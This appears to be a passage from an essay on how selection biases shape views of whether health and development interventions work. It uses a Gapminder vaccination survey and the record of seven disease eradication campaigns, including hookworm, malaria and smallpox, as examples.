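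Surveys suggest that this affects what people believe. In 2017 the Gapminder Foundation asked nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries whether 20, 50 or 80% of the world's one-year-olds had received some vaccination. Only 13% chose the right answer, 80%, fewer than the third who would have done so by guessing at random.

Other kinds of selection make interventions look better than they are. Governments advertise their successes, and journals prefer studies that find an effect. Rossi also suggested, again half joking, that officials evaluate only the programmes they expect to fail, which would make interventions look worse than they are. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases across all interventions.

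Disease eradication is a useful test because there is a complete list of major attempts, including the failures. International organisations have run major campaigns to eradicate seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, Guinea worm and polio. Only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. The first four failed, and the campaigns against Guinea worm and polio continue.

So most of these campaigns have missed their stated aim. But cases of Guinea worm and polio have fallen by more than 99% since the 1980s, and dozens of countries eliminated malaria during or after the campaign against it. The hookworm campaign, which began in the American South around 1910, left many people still infected. Even so, the economist Hoyt Bleakley found that school attendance afterwards rose most in places where hookworm had been most common.
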